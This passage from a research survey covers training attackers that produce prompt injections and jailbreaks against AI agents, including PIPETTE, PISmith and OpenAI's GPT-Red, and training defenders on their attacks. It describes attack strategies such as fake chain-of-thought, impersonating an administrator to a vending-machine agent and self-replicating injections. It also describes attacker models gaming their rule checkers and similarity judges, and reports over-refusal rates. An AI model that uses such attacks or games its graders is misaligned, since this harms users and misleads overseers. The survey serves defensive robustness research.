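PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four settings. But three of the four differences amount to only one or two tasks, at 2.5 percentage points per task. The largest difference was for Qwen with reinforcement learning, where the attacks broke 19 tasks after training on PISmith's collection and 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. Every rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests one training run per setting, so chance could explain much of the pattern. The results better support the weaker conclusion that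 2,850 extra attacks on Qwen brought no clear benefit.

Caution may also explain part of the gap on Qwen. The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed fewer ordinary tasks, and an agent that acts less often gives an attacker fewer chances. The same applies to Llama after fine-tuning, which completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks.

The choice of test tasks limits the results too. Because each search needs so many runs per task, He and colleagues picked tasks on which simple stored attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen model, and favoured those where the agent had also finished the user's task. The rates therefore come from a stress test on tasks known to be vulnerable and don't measure the risk on a typical task.

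### New wording without new strategies

He et al. suspect that PISmith mostly repeated the same strategies, meaning ways to get the target model to abandon the user's task, such as pretending that the task is already finished. If so, most of its extra attacks applied a known strategy to another task, and the target model had little left to learn from them. PISmith's entropy bonus does not prevent this, because new wording alone raises entropy, and the bonus shrinks once attacks start to work.

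Hong and colleagues had earlier tried to reward variety directly by giving their attacker two novelty rewards. One was higher when a prompt shared fewer short word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts. The other was higher when the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, was less similar to the embeddings of those earlier prompts. The resulting prompts were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning and at least about as effective.

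The attacker also found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat to give replies a classifier rated toxic. Some of the published examples look like classifier errors, including one in which the model merely denied that college football is a real activity. Rewarding novelty can therefore lead an attacker to find new mistakes in the reward model instead of new weaknesses in the target.

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated an attack's goal from its style. A language model first wrote a varied list of goals, and the attacker then made several attempts at each. To compare styles, the researchers removed from each attack's embedding φ the part that the goals' embeddings could account for:

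φ_style = φ − φP

where P is the projection onto the goals' embeddings. After the first attempt, an attack earned more if its φ_style differed from those of earlier attempts. The attacker could also raise its variety score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

The table shows their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean less similar embeddings.

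| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The novelty rewards made the attacks four times as varied as ordinary reinforcement learning did, but Beutel and colleagues still found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". Their own method did better, though it was rewarded for what the last column measures. Only 3% of its attacks achieved the specific goal they were given, because the attacker mostly optimized a general score for unsafe content.

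The clearest evidence of this problem comes from Wen and colleagues, who added variety rewards to RL-Hammer. A reward for low word overlap led the attacker to change letter case and wording. A reward for distant embeddings led it to put unrelated questions before the same core attack. The researchers also had a language model judge similarity. When the attacker trained on this judge's ratings, the average rating fell from 0.96 to 0.00, and 98% of the attacks still worked. When the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy throughout.

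Separate runs of RL-Hammer settled on different strategies, so a developer could get some variety just by pooling attacks from several runs. He and colleagues did not compare this option with PIPETTE.

Another approach changes the attacker's objective. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce each attack in proportion to its reward. RePULSe's mass-covering training has a similar purpose. The 2024 paper reports that earlier attackers collapsed or failed even with novelty rewards, and that models trained on the GFlowNet's attacks resisted other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The second result is early evidence that variety helps the defence. But Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) write in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNets are also prone to instability and mode collapse, especially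 when rewards are noisy.

### Measuring coverage by strategy

PIPETTE compares descriptions of how attacks work instead of comparing their text. He and colleagues adapted the measure from earlier work on jailbreaks:

1. A small language model reads each successful attack and describes every strategy in it, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
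3. Sparse dictionary learning finds 32 vectors, the dictionary, that can rebuild all the descriptions, using only a few entries for each.
4. A language model gives each entry a name and a description in words, and the method merges near-duplicates.
5. To score a new attack, the method describes its strategies in the same way and finds the entries that best rebuild each description. A larger language model reads the top five and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them gives the explainability score.

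The third step minimises

½ · ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · Σ|Γ|

The columns of X are the description vectors, the columns of D are the dictionary entries, and Γ gives the amount of each entry in each description. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second, with weight α, penalises the use of many entries. An attack that combines two known strategies can therefore be rebuilt from two existing entries and does not need a new one.

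The attacker's coverage reward is

r_cov = success · (1 − explainability score)

where success is 1 or 0, so a failed attack earns nothing for being unusual. The attacker also earns the ordinary reward for success, with twice the weight, and a small one for format. PIPETTE compares each kind of reward separately within a group of six attacks.

Suppose all six attacks on a task succeed, five with familiar strategies that score 1 and one with a newer strategy that scores 0.25. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from this group. In PIPETTE, the coverage rewards are 0 for the familiar attacks and 0.75 for the newer one, so the update makes the newer attack more likely.

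Every 25 steps, PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary from its old records and new attacks that scored below 0.5. Without this, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. Keeping the old records stops the attacker from earning the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

He and colleagues tested whether the older attackers had stopped finding new strategies. At successive points in training, they built a dictionary from each attacker's successes so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject's attacks, which none of the attackers had trained on. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped rising, or fell, after the first two intervals. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

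These scores are only a rough guide to coverage. PISmith's collection only grows, so it cannot lose a strategy, yet its score sometimes fell. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the dictionary. If so, the score depends on how often a strategy appears as well as whether it appears.

The rating scale also penalizes partial coverage heavily. Suppose an attack has two essential parts and one minor part, and the dictionary covers one essential part and the minor one. Essential parts count double, so coverage is three-fifths. The rating would be 2, but it drops to 1 because an essential part is missing, and the final score is zero. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean three times as many strategies as a score of 0.20.

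He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the ratings against human judgement. RL-Hammer's attacker learned to fool a language-model judge of similarity, and PIPETTE's attacker might learn to write attacks that sound new when described but aren't. The ChatInject test partly guards against this because its attacks came from elsewhere, but it covers only one family. Training target models on the collection is a more direct test.

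### The same training on PIPETTE's attacks

He and colleagues repeated the first study's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning using PIPETTE's attacks. The table compares the results with those from the better of the two earlier collections in each setting.

| Target model and training | Worst-case attack success, PIPETTE's attacks | Lower of the two earlier rates | Benign utility, PIPETTE's attacks | Higher of the two earlier rates |
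|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 27.5% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 2.5% | 12.5% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 25.0% | 35.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 5.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 16.5% |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer. Across the four settings, the worst attack succeeded on 15 of 160 tasks after training on PIPETTE's collection, 33 after RL-Hammer's and 43 after PISmith's. Benign utility was higher or nearly the same, so the agents did not become safer merely by doing less.

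But PIPETTE's attacker was also the most successful during training. It broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama, and supplied the most attacks, 8,299 and 2,112 respectively. Success in training is therefore an unreliable guide to protection, but the results do not show that greater success weakens protection.

PIPETTE's attacker also spread its attempts over more tasks. At each step, it made six attempts at each of 12 tasks, while RL-Hammer and PISmith each covered four tasks, with 32 and 16 attempts per task. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE visited each training task about five times on average, and the others less than twice. PIPETTE's attacker also began with fine-tuning on a few simple stored attacks, which RL-Hammer's recipe does not require. Either difference could have widened the range of attacks collected, even without the coverage reward.

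No experiment in the paper removes only the coverage reward or trains on equally large samples from the three collections. The closest comparison is between PIPETTE and PISmith on Qwen, where PIPETTE broke 395 of the 560 training tasks, PISmith broke 385, and PIPETTE's collection was only 16% larger. Training on PIPETTE's attacks still led to far lower worst-case attack success, at 20.0% compared with 47.5% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% compared with 12.5% after fine-tuning. A difference in the attacks themselves is a plausible explanation, but He and colleagues do not call strategy coverage the only cause.

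### Training the agent to finish its task

The full version of PIPETTE also changes how the target model trains. The model first learns from 384 of its own examples to make two checks before acting. It looks for instructions in the latest tool output, then checks that each planned action serves the user's request. It then trains with reinforcement learning on tasks, a quarter of which contain no attack. The model gets one reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the planted instruction, and another for making the checks properly.

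A single reward for a whole run does not show which words caused a failure. An agent that obeyed the attacker and one that ignored the attack but gave up early both score zero. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token y that the model writes after reading an attack:

log( p(y | context, told to ignore the attack) / p(y | context, told to obey it) )

The same model computes both probabilities. If a token in the attacker's account number has probability 0.01 under the first instruction and 0.5 under the second, its score is about −3.9, so training makes that token less likely. Tokens that are equally likely under both instructions score zero. To keep this signal from overwhelming the others, PIPETTE subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and weights it by 0.1.

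The next table shows the results of adding these parts one at a time, with Qwen3-4B as the target model and PIPETTE's attacks as the training data throughout. The first two columns of numbers are for ChatInject.

| Training | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
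| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the attacks provided most of the protection against this stored attack. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work under attack. The token scores account for the last gain in benign utility, four of the 97 tasks.

He and colleagues then ran the two adaptive searches against agents trained with the full method. They compared these agents with ones trained by two earlier defences, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. The attack success rates below are for the same 40 tasks as before.

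| Target model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
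| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE greatly reduced attack success on all three models with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. Under attack, however, Qwen3.6-27B completed fewer of its users' tasks after training, falling from 97.5% in both searches to 87.5% during TAP and 90.0% during the genetic search. Even when no attack succeeded in 40 tasks, the true success rate on similar tasks could still be up to about 9%.

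Stronger attackers might do much better. Both searches used a model with only four billion parameters to write the attacks, and neither had instructions tailored to PIPETTE. He and colleagues also did not train a new attacker against the finished agents. In Yin and colleagues' tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B, TAP succeeded only 11% of the time on average, compared with 87% for PISmith. An agent that resists TAP may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker trained against that agent.

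PIPETTE also runs only one round of training. Its attacker trains against the original agent, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after the agent's own training. The PIPETTE paper leaves further rounds to future work and warns that a new attacker might succeed too rarely to learn. PISmith's entropy bonus and extra weight on rare successes were designed for that situation. Yin and colleagues also suggest training their attacker alongside the target model, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

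## GPT-Red: a learned attacker in production training

In July 2026 OpenAI published an account of GPT-Red, a prompt generator that learns alongside the models it attacks. Wallace and colleagues used about as much compute on it as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red first trained together with a group of defender models. The finished GPT-Red then supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI also released in July.

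### What the attacker can change

Most of the training concerned prompt injection. Some injections were indirect, like those in PIPETTE, and reached the agent through its tools. Others were direct, meaning chat messages that try to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from an app's developer. GPT-Red also trained to produce jailbreaks, though less.

Wallace and colleagues built many of the scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, including web searches, email and coding. Each scenario limits what GPT-Red can change, usually to one tool response or a few unimportant files. For example, GPT-Red can rewrite a single search result, but not the search tool or the user's instruction file. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it may replace.

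One training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a scenario, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. Let GPT-Red try out drafts on the defender. It sees how the defender responds and can revise the attack.
3. Check the final attack. If it breaks the scenario's rules, GPT-Red earns nothing.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
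5. Score both sides and update both models.

The attacker is much stronger when it can try out drafts. In a test with a model that had no special training, revising one attack over many queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that test many variants at once.

### Rewards and multiple defenders

For an indirect injection, GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender carries out the planted goal. The defender gets one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. GPT-Red therefore gains nothing by merely confusing the defender, whereas the opposed rewards in Self-RedTeam had the weakness that an attacker could gain this way.

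For jailbreaks, a grader rates how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that rating, and the defender tries to lower it. Filters reject attacks that already contain the harmful material, such as a request to translate it, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

For direct injections, programs often check whether the defender broke a rule, and GPT-Red's precursors learned to exploit those programs. In one example, the defender was told not to use emoji or other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common. These tricks reveal a fault in the scoring more than in the defender, and training on them could teach a model to refuse reasonable requests.

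In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, each robust to different attacks. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. They also report varied attacks within a single scenario, but they judged the variety by reading examples and give no measure of it.

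During co-training, the attacker might also forget old strategies as it learns new ones. In a separate self-play run, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so there was little sign of forgetting.

Wallace and colleagues also ran a version of the comparison that CHASE lacked. They trained defenders against three attackers: a prompted model that did not learn, a prompted model that could try out drafts, and an attacker trained by self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. However, five of the six benchmarks they describe for direct injections consist of attacks from OpenAI's own automated attackers, most of which were trained. This favours a defender that has practised against a trained attacker.

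### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, alongside many other kinds of tasks. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes GPT-Red learning from GPT-5.6's responses, so this stage resembles CHASE and PIPETTE more than Self-RedTeam.

The attacker and the production models still adapt to each other from one release to the next. OpenAI had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ), and GPT-Red then trained against models up to GPT-5.5. Each release is like one of MART's alternating rounds, so a weakness that appears only during GPT-5.6's training can't be targeted until the next attacker is trained.

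### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, which GPT-Red had not trained on. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Part of that gap comes from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. GPT-5.1 was a fairly easy target, since OpenAI had not yet begun training its models on attacks from strong automated attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

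In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with false information that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The test covered only one system, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent.

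### How well GPT-5.6 resists

An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought. The planted text imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. Another research group independently found the same kind of attack, so defending against it probably protects models from attackers other than GPT-Red.

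On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. Overall, it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect injections against Sol, about 75 times the direct rate. The rates were slightly lower for the two cheaper models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

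The table compares these figures with other tests of GPT-5.6.

| Attacks | What the test holds back from training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Test scenarios | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | Test scenarios | 3.77% of attempts |
| Stored human attacks from the 2025 competition | The attacks and their scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks on unfamiliar tasks | Stronger attacks, whole datasets and all agentic coding | 11% to under 50% |

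The last row gives the most evidence about coverage. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each type of task, and every agentic coding task, out of training. GPT-5.6 became much more robust on these tests, so the training carried over to stronger attacks and new settings. But about one attack in nine still worked even on the test where it did best. The tests are deliberately hard, and some contain labelling errors that prevent any model from getting a perfect score, so they overstate the risk in ordinary use.

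The 0.05% figure is much weaker evidence of coverage, because GPT-Red generated both the test attacks and the training attacks, so any kind of attack it never generates is missing from both. The perfect score on the stored human attacks also means less than it seems to, because human attacks had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1.

### What the training cost

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that they checked for over-refusal with dedicated tests. They give no scores for either.

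They also do not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so comparing releases cannot show how much of the added robustness came from GPT-Red, or whether training on its attacks weakened some ability that other improvements restored. The experiment with three attackers is better evidence that a learned attacker helps, but it used a smaller defender and covered only direct injections.

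### Tests with other attackers

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, and resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

The card also gives results from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems and runs public attack competitions. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

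The 27.0% figure allows 15 attempts and OpenAI's 3.77% allows only one, so they are not directly comparable. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, 27.0% would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt. The average success rate per attempt would be higher if most of the successes came from a few vulnerable scenarios.

Comparing how much the success rates fell between Sol and Astra is more informative. The rate for GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while the rate in Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of about three. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in other ways. Astra also had its safeguards enabled in Gray Swan's test, so training may not explain the whole improvement there. But the pattern matches the WildJailbreak experiment, in which training worked far better against attacks from the same source as the training data than against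 attacks from other sources.

OpenAI has also begun to test against attackers that it did not use for training. Half of the prompts in Astra's stored jailbreak tests came from such an attacker, and Astra refused most of the harmful requests. Another test used held-out attackers that adapt over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from those used in training. Held-out attackers test coverage better than GPT-Red's own success rate does, although OpenAI developed them too.

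### Attacks that GPT-Red rarely practised

GPT-Red had less training on image-based injections, attacks that unfold over several turns, and jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the versions that went into ChatGPT in August, suggests that this matters. Against attackers that adapted their jailbreaks over a conversation, the new models did about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI was still changing this test and treats the results as a rough indication.

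The same card includes a fixed test that was no longer useful. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, resisted every known injection in a stored set aimed at connected apps. OpenAI had retired the test by the time it released Astra.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will keep covering conversational and image-based attacks. OpenAI also continues to use external red-teaming, additional safeguards and live monitoring.

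A learned attacker can also find problems that a fixed set of prompts is unlikely to include. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents that read one of these injections copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI saw this only in simulations and plans to train future models against it. A low failure rate per attempt is less reassuring than usual for these injections, because each successful injection can create new attempts.

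### Other laboratories

Wallace and colleagues write that rewarding a model for resisting stored or prompted attacks is already common practice, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. They say earlier efforts, including Google DeepMind's 2025 work on defending Gemini, either prompted an attacker without training it or trained one on narrow goals in few settings. GPT-Red, they say, differs by using a wider range of scenarios and more training.

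A capable model may need no special training to be useful in this role. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Anvil has Claude search for jailbreaks in the company's models and design better safeguards. Inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam asked GPT-6.1 Sol to repair a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B that someone had modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Over 12 hours, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the Gemma model on them, checked the results and tried again.

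On held-out questions, the number of judgements that found harmful help fell from 470 of 663 to one, compared with 26 for Google's official version. Needless refusals rose from none to 25 of 348, while the official version had eight. The held-out questions came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, the same two public collections as the questions that guided the repair, and no attacker tried to get around the new refusals.

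### Keeping a trained attacker

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it deploys. This separation avoids the main objection to Self-RedTeam's shared weights. GPT-Red could still be stolen, as could RePULSe's generator, and the thief would have a tool that can break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5 and adapt its attacks to a particular agent.

Withholding GPT-Red only partly keeps its capabilities from attackers. OpenAI has published examples of its attacks, and others discovered fake chain-of-thought without it. GPT-5.5 also outperformed human red-teamers once it could test its drafts, so an attacker with a strong general model and a copy of the target could reproduce some of what GPT-Red does. Withholding it also hinders defenders, because outside researchers cannot run it against their own agents or check whether a model that resists it also resists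 an equally strong attacker trained by someone else.
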